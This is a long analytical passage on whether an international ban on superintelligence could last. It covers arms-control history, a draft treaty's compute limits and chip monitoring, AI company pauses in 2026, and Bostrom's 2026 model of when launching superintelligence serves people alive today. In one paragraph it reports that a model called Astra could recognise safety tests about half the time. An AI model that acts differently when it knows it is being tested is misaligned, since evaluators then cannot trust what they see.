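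Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials thought inspectors would fail to catch cheating and would expose the secrets of companies that followed the rules.

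Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme just as they were joining the Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

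Most other countries seem to have kept their promise, chiefly because they gave up so little by doing so. Few had ever tried to make biological weapons, and the strongest powers had nuclear ones. The risk of disgrace also helped, because governments had already agreed in 1925 not to use germ warfare. When the Soviet violation came to light, the Americans did not restart their own programme, because they still had no use for it.

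The convention therefore survived a huge violation, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive even a small one if a single project could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about nuclear weapons in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs anyway, and North Korea joined and then left. Most people still count that treaty as a success, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think four exceptions to a ban on superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

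### A pause of seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg put off the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed riskiest, and as far as anyone knows, every researcher complied.

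About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, but that a few experiments should still not be done. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and soon began to relax them, because the feared accidents had not happened. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made by bacteria.

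This was conditional relinquishment on a small scale, and it worked. The scientists stopped, set a condition for resuming, met it and went back to work. But meeting the condition took only a few months and some careful thought. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the scientists knew one another, and most depended on public grants. Nobody had to give up a career or risk losing a war. If the scientists at Asilomar had decided that the work must wait until 2015, some laboratory would probably have resumed it long before then.

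Scientists' restraint over germline editing has lasted longer, and Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds it encouraging. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he estimates that tens of thousands of people could do such editing alone, but says a taboo stops nearly all of them.

| What helps restraint last | Biological weapons, 1972 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
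|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain by cheating | Yes, for most states | No | No |
| Facilities that outsiders can see | No | Partly, because scientists publish | Yes for large training runs, no for research on algorithms |
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes at the frontier, but others follow |
| A good substitute | Nuclear and conventional weapons | The same work with precautions | Existing AI and specialised systems |
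| Stigma | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that whether a ban lasts depends mostly on how much people want the technology. The ban on biological weapons lasted, although nobody could check compliance, because few governments wanted the weapons. Biologists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA, and resumed work as soon as they had a reasonable excuse. Governments and companies want advanced AI at least as much, so a ban would have to rely heavily on inspection.

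Inspection has worked between enemies. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which both armies considered useful, and to let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted 31 years, though its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and withdrew in 2019. A ban on AI would have to last longer than this treaty did, and its inspections would have to be permanent.

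### Watching the chips

Inspectors could start with the specialised chips that AI companies need for training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factories. Under the treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, informants and electricity use.

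The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would stop companies from training new models with as much computation as those they already have. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move it into a monitored building.

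The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 running at half that speed would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But a government could afford to hide 1,600 chips, worth perhaps $50 million, and finish the same run in two weeks, using about as much electricity as a small factory. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on finding the chips that countries already have, since monitoring only new ones would leave plenty for a secret project.

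Better algorithms are a greater threat to a long ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Suppose a dangerous AI would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods (an invented figure). The table shows what a five-month training run would require as methods improved.

| Years of progress at the past rate | FLOP needed | H100 chips needed | Power for the chips | Status under the draft treaty |
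|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 160,000 | 112 megawatts | Illegal |
| 6.3 | 10^24 | 160 | 112 kilowatts | Legal with approval |
| 10.5 | 10^22 | 2 | About 1 kilowatt | Legal without approval |

At first the project would use as much power as about 90,000 American homes, and a satellite could spot it. Ten years later, the hardware for the same project would fit under a desk. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

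They therefore want to ban research on more efficient ways to train general AI and on better AI chips. To keep the 10^24 limit effective for 40 years in this example, the research ban would have to slow progress to about 16 per cent of its past rate (6.3 ÷ 40). For 75 years, the figure is about 8 per cent. This might be possible, because much of the past progress probably depended on large experiments, which the limits on chips would prevent. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing at once, and the next such idea might come without warning.

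A ban on AI research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they would rely on interviews, spies and whistleblowers to keep track of them. The Soviet programme Biopreparat suggests that these methods could miss a secret project for years. It employed tens of thousands of people and ran for some 16 years before Pasechnik told the West about it, and a secret AI project might need only a few hundred people. However, inspectors could check the models in monitored data centres for methods that researchers were not supposed to have discovered, an advantage that nobody had over the Soviet Union.

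AI has also made the research ban harder to enforce since Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. The draft concentrates on controlling how people train new models, but they warned that governments would also have to control how people run existing ones once AI could do much of the work of AI research. AI can now do some of that work, so a secret project could replace some of its scientists with software and have fewer people who might defect.

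In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, a ban on one technology can only delay it while other research continues. This counts heavily against a permanent ban, but it matters less to people who want to wait for enhancement, because the conjecture includes no timescale and they need only a few decades.

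### Who would run the ban

The version of the treaty on the book's website would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. A council of 15 countries would approve surprise inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues replaced this council with one that would start with only the United States and China and decide unanimously. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run.

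This is more realistic, since the two governments are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a matter of national security. But the council also approves surprise inspections, so either government could apparently block one on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about anthrax. To make up for this, both countries are to keep spying on each other under the draft. There is also little evidence that surprise inspections work, since the chemical weapons treaty has allowed them since 1997 and no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

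Other countries could still race ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. MIRI argues that the two countries could hold back the rest of the world because their coalition would control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The draft agreement also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on a project to build superintelligence.

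Such threats could work against a small country but would be reckless against China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI. Between those two, the ban depends on each government believing that superintelligence would probably kill its own people too. Bourgon says that nobody wins "a race to be the first to lose control". Ronald Reagan became depressed after watching a television film about nuclear war, and Bourgon thinks this helped lead him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. But by then everyone knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas leaders would have to fear superintelligence before anyone had built it.

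*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, written by a co-author of the treaty, uses the history of arms control to show that governments have done similar things before, but not to argue that this treaty would be easy. MIRI expects the two countries to start small, with promises not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and then to share information about their chips and announce large training runs in advance. They have already agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which is a useful start, though neither government gave up anything it wanted.

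In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a ban that could begin inside one country. Developers would report how much computing they use to train and run AI, and governments would cap both uses. Manufacturers could build the caps into the chips, as they build security features into phones. Companies whose systems combined high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Companies that built more limited tools would have legal protection.

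Existing models can now do research, so Aguirre's cap on running AI addresses a danger that limits on training miss. Liability would also make cautious companies slow down without on-site inspections. But it would do little to stop a secret government project, and a company that expected to gain control of the world economy might risk a lawsuit. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people had the scientific understanding and institutions to handle them, without requiring anyone to be enhanced first.

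### What had happened by December 2026

No government has adopted anything like these plans. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors may catch carelessness, but these steps do not limit how capable AI can become.

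People inside the industry want more than this. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI down, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

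Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

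Anthropic has postponed one training run while continuing its research, and the delay will probably make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the effect is two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress,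 so they are not independent, but even if they were ten times too low, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by less than four years.

Outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had also used its share prospectus to tell investors about one, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

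*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it could recognise a test about half the time, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

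In these pauses, as in 1974, the people doing the work chose to stop and decided when to resume. But the biologists all stopped together. An AI company that stops alone keeps losing customers and researchers to its rivals, so it will probably pause only for as long as it can stay near the front. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

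### Bostrom's list of failures

Bostrom doubts that longer pauses would go as planned. He lists 14 ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, work could move to secret laboratories or less cooperative countries, as Kurzweil warned in 2000, and accusations of cheating could themselves lead to conflict. Scher and colleagues accept that this might happen, and that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the ban and building superintelligence before a secret project does.

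A government might also exempt its armed forces. AI research would then move from companies to the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. The draft treaty has no such exemption, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to enter each other's military data centres. The United States and Russia let each other inspect missile bases during the 1990s, but those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them. An inspector who examines a training run might learn valuable secrets.

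Enforcement could become oppressive. Bostrom fears that strong controls would push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. Bourgon says he wouldn't want to live in an international police state, and hopes that taboo would make much of the policing unnecessary. These answers are good for the early years, when the rules would affect data centres and a small profession. If algorithms kept improving, however, the state would have to watch more and more people for the same protection, and it would become harder to trust as the ban aged.

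Bostrom also worries that AI would leap ahead when a pause ended if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it, much as Forethought warned about a breakdown of Plan A. The draft treaty would restrict research on chips and algorithms to prevent this. But it lets countries keep their existing chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country that abandoned the agreement could move quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, starting again might take a decade or more. Such a ban would be safer but much more expensive, and fewer governments would sign it.

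Some items on the list apply more to campaigners than to treaties. If campaigners call for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them. That was a reasonable fear in 2023, when nobody heeded the open letter calling for a pause. Three years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wanted the option to pause, so the letter's failure can't have completely discredited the idea. Bostrom adds that a pause might cause a recession and make people fight over what was left. Semafor's *View* suggests that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if development stopped, which would make a recession milder. Investors who paid for data centres hoping for far more capable AI would still lose a great deal.

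Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead time for extra precautions. This needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but it is far too short for enhanced children to grow up. An international prohibition could last long enough, but Bostrom thinks it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

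He compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the agreed date arrived, leaders could decide to wait a little longer, even if nobody were weak-willed. Healthy people who could safely wait would make the decision each time, and by the new date others like them would have replaced them.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success in solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible but leave plenty of room for argument, and the draft agreement would be hard to leave. A country would have to give a year's notice before withdrawing, during which the others could make sure it no longer had the means to build superintelligence. Changing the basic terms would require the agreement of both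 the United States and China, so either could refuse even if enhanced researchers announced in 2080 that they had solved alignment.

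## What waiting costs: Bostrom's 2026 model

Even a ban that ended exactly on time would lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, so at today's rate about 2.5 billion would die during a 40-year ban. If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, many of them would have lived much longer without the ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom weighed these losses against the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone.

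Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. A roulette player can put the gun down and be safe, but a patient with severe heart disease is in danger either way. The operation might kill them at once, and without it they have a small chance of dying every day. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

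The comparison fits an individual better than it fits humanity as a whole. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but humanity can continue through their descendants, and a failed launch would end that too. Bostrom deliberately set this consideration aside by taking a person-affecting view, which judges each option by its effects on existing people. He left the impersonal view for later work.

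### Now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence (roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

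If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The threshold also depends on who gets the treatment. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper asked why he assumed everyone would get it, when billionaires might keep it for themselves. If a tenth of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77 per cent (1 − 40/176).

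Another commenter pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Most people would find that horrifying, though it is arguably better than a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to progress.

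### How long to wait for safer AI

In the next version of the model, people can choose when to launch the AI. Until they launch, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a fixed percentage every year. People should keep waiting as long as another year improves the odds of a successful launch by more than it reduces their chance of living to see one.

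If the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of AI risk. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have had an 80 per cent chance of success, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year removes 5 points of risk for a loss of only about 1.25, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

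Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is today's AI risk and r is the rate at which it falls (0.105 if it falls by 10 per cent a year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

The table shows some of the results. The longest wait in the first row is 31.4 years, not 14.3 as printed in Bostrom's paper. A commenter on the paper found the misprint by running the model again.

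| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Most of the waits are short. If safety research is fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Waits of several decades make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

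Under the model, it is still best to launch at a level of risk that most people would find shocking. If the risk starts high and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. By then, another year of research would save fewer existing people than would die during that year.

### Discounting, risk aversion and a late pause

The figures so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tried a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, compared with about 18 for life without superintelligence. In a choice between now and never, the threshold falls from 97 to about 44 per cent (1 − 18.2/32.6), so the higher figure depends on valuing distant years almost as much as near ones.

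Discounting also lengthens some of the waits. With an 80 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, it raises the best wait from 14 to 76 years. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 27 years, because people lose more by putting off the better life.

People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounted for this reluctance with a typical estimate from health economics, under which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much (35^0.74). With a 50 per cent risk falling by a tenth each year, for example, this lengthens the best wait only from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The estimate comes from research on ordinary lifespans, so it may not apply to a choice involving 1,400 years.

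In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system they could launch, because they can study it directly and use it to help. In one scenario this system is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. For about four months after it arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year. The rate is 25 per cent for the following year, 5 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent after that. The best pause before launching is 1.3 years if the risk today is 50 per cent, and five years if it is 95 per cent.

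Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend almost the opposite. If they are right about the danger, everyone might die during the period Bostrom considers most useful for safety research.

Bostrom also modelled safety tests for a system whose risk is initially unknown. The chance that the system fails a test equals its actual risk. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. Tests would help less if a dangerous system could recognise them.

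### What a wait for enhancement would cost

None of Bostrom's scenarios includes enhanced researchers. In the scenarios with changing rates, safety research slows in the long run, while supporters of enhancement expect it to speed up after several decades. But we can use his simplest assumptions to calculate what existing people would lose from such a wait. The following calculation is not his, and it makes the best case for waiting by assuming that the enhanced researchers would remove all the risk from AI.

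With a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 37 per cent of the people alive today would survive a 40-year wait. The average person would live about 25 years during the wait and have a 37 per cent chance of another 1,400 years, an expected total of about 540 years (25 + 0.368 × 1,400). Launching now gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, where x is today's AI risk. Waiting is therefore better only if x is above about 61 per cent (1 − 540/1,400).

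| Length of wait | People alive today who would survive it | Waiting is better if today's AI risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% | 21% |
| 25 years | 54% | 45% |
| 40 years | 37% | 61% |
| 75 years | 15% | 82% |

Enhancement before birth would probably take 40 to 75 years to produce results, so the last two rows matter most. If the risk is above 95 per cent, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to believe, even the longest wait is in the interests of people alive today. At the 5 to 30 per cent that many others in AI safety expect, existing people would lose far more than they gained from a 40-year wait, even if it worked perfectly.

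The constant death rate is the least realistic assumption. Young people rarely die, and about half the world's population is under 33. If everyone lived to exactly 73, about half of those alive today would survive a 40-year wait, and the threshold would fall to just under 50 per cent. But nobody alive today would survive a 75-year wait, so the threshold for that wait would rise to about 97 per cent. A ban that lasted a few decades would therefore harm existing people less than the table implies, and one that lasted a lifetime would harm them more.

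The figure of 1,400 years matters much less. Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, but raising it to a million would increase the threshold for a 40-year wait only from 61 to 63 per cent. When the possible lifespan is that long, the threshold depends almost entirely on people's chance of living long enough to get it.

The calculation also leaves out the option of a shorter wait with ordinary safety research. Suppose today's risk is 80 per cent. If unenhanced researchers can reduce it by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 14 years, and the average person can then expect about 820 more years, compared with 540 from a perfect 40-year wait for enhancement. If they can reduce it by only 1 per cent a year, the best short wait gives about 310 years, so waiting for enhancement is better. The two plans are about equal when ordinary research cuts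 the risk by 3 to 4 per cent a year.

So the case for the long wait again depends on whether Dai is right that unenhanced people can't solve alignment. The wait wastes lives if he is wrong, but if he is right it could be worthwhile even for people who care only about those alive today.

Those people would differ on when to launch. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safe one. An 80-year-old with ten years left would live longer on average with a launch now, unless the risk was above 99 per cent. A child with a 90 per cent chance of surviving a 40-year wait would do better to wait if the risk was above about 7 per cent. Bostrom thinks governments should usually launch sooner if they give extra weight to the worse off, in line with some theories of justice.

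Bostrom rejects the view that people who have had 70 good years lose little by dying, though he accepts that it would justify much longer waits. He thinks the view seems plausible mainly because old age now involves illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

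### If doctors slowed ageing first

Waiting is harmful mainly because people age and die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore says that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could make much longer waits worthwhile. If people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a 9.5-year wait today (5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5).

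The effect can be large in his more detailed model too. If developers already had a system they could launch, with an 80 per cent risk, the best pause would be about 6 years at today's death rate. If the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 years for people who discounted the future by 1.5 per cent a year rather than 3 per cent.

Some readers thought this possibility deserved more attention in the paper. One complained that Bostrom had varied many other assumptions but never estimated how likely such a treatment was. Others suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would lengthen the wait that is best for existing people. He thought there was at least a decent chance that today's methods preserve people well enough, but noted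 that hardly anyone signs up.

Anyone who wants a ban until people are enhanced therefore has a strong reason to also fund research on ageing. That research could help people who are already adults, whereas enhancement would mostly go to people not yet born. The exception for AI in biology that Yudkowsky once considered would also help, provided inspectors could stop developers from using it as cover to build more general systems. But Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

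### Counting future people

An impersonal view justifies much longer waits. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems, a loss he called "astronomical waste". The supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

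Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste only about 1 per cent of a billion-year future. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a 40-year ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by four millionths of a percentage point (40 ÷ 1 billion).

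Bostrom added at the time that someone who cared only about existing people would have to give more weight to speed, because those people would otherwise die before benefiting. The 2026 paper develops that point, so it is less of a reversal than it may seem.

The calculation about galaxies counts only the loss from arriving late, but humanity might also destroy itself during the wait. A ban on AI would not prevent nuclear war or engineered plagues, and a superintelligence might have protected people from them. If this background risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 96.1 per cent chance of surviving a 40-year wait (0.999^40). If the enhanced researchers then reduced the AI risk to 5 per cent, the chance of success would be 91.3 per cent (0.961 × 0.95). Waiting would therefore be worthwhile if today's AI risk was above 8.7 per cent.

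| Background risk per year | Threshold for a 40-year wait | Threshold for a 75-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 36.4% | 55.3% |

Nobody knows the true background risk. The last row is very pessimistic, because a nuclear war would count only if it led to extinction or permanently ruined humanity's prospects. But Bostrom expects the risk to increase as other technologies become more powerful. A government that banned AI for decades would need to spend much more on defences against engineered diseases, or it might replace one existential risk with another.

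The ban could also go wrong. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, an even chance that the ban would collapse after 40 years, leaving people to face today's AI risk, would raise the threshold from 8.7 to about 12 per cent. If there were instead a 5 per cent chance that the ban became permanent and kept humanity from reaching most of its potential, the threshold would be about 13 per cent. These increases are modest, so an imperfect ban could still be worthwhile on this view. It would be harder to justify if a collapse led to a race more dangerous than today's.

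The two moral views disagree even without enhancement. Bostrom cites earlier work on balancing background risk against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. The rule is to wait until the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch is no greater than the yearly background risk. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. On the person-affecting view, they should wait eight months.

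That is a good argument for a long ban, but not necessarily for one that lasts until people are enhanced. At the same rate of progress, 40 years of ordinary research would reduce the risk from 20 to about 0.3 per cent, leaving very little risk for enhancement to remove.

### Should only existing people count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström was 58 at the time, so an early launch might have been in his interest under the model, but he cares about future generations. He thinks Bostrom's remark about leaving the impersonal view for later is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions after publishing the argument for them.

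Bostrom told commenters that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that philosophers can learn something by studying one part at a time. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. But in the conclusion he also calls surgery the appropriate comparison, without repeating that this applies only if future people don't count. When a commenter predicted that others would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

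Another objection is that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. In a comment under Bostrom's paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit said that they also want their children to be happy, and the world not to end and to remain understandable. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives might roughly balance out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had not written.

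The reply about parents works only for relatives who are already alive. Someone who hopes to have great-grandchildren has no equivalent reason to hurry. And if many existing people want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that wish, which matters even on a view that counts only existing people. Bostrom's calculation leaves this out, so it is incomplete even as an account of what existing people want.

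The model also treats death as the worst outcome. A commenter argued that an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could let them dominate everyone else forever, which might be worse than dying. This risk makes an early launch less attractive, but the same thing could happen after a long ban.

Häggström also objected that the paper never mentions consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. In reply to a similar comment from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

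That answers the charge that the analysis ignores the patient's right to choose, but either everyone has this operation or no one does, so patients who refuse could undergo it anyway. A ban also overrides people's choices, though less severely. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 20 per cent risk for the chance of a cure, and a ban would take that choice away. But they would die of an illness they already had, whereas a failed launch would also kill healthy people who had wanted to wait.

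Philosophers have not settled whether possible people should count. A common objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. If parents can have either a child whose life would be barely good or a different child whose life would be wonderful, choosing the first harms nobody, because that child would not otherwise exist. Many people still think the choice is wrong. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a growing number of philosophers accept that the choice is permissible, while others have developed person-affecting views that forbid it.

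A long ban raises this problem on a large scale, because it would change which people met and when they had children. After a few decades, most young people would be different individuals from those who would have been born without the ban. On a strict person-affecting view, their happiness gives no reason to choose it.

People can compromise between these views. A commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter tested. Twenty-eight years is almost long enough for the first strongly enhanced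 children to grow up and start work, if the biology goes very well.
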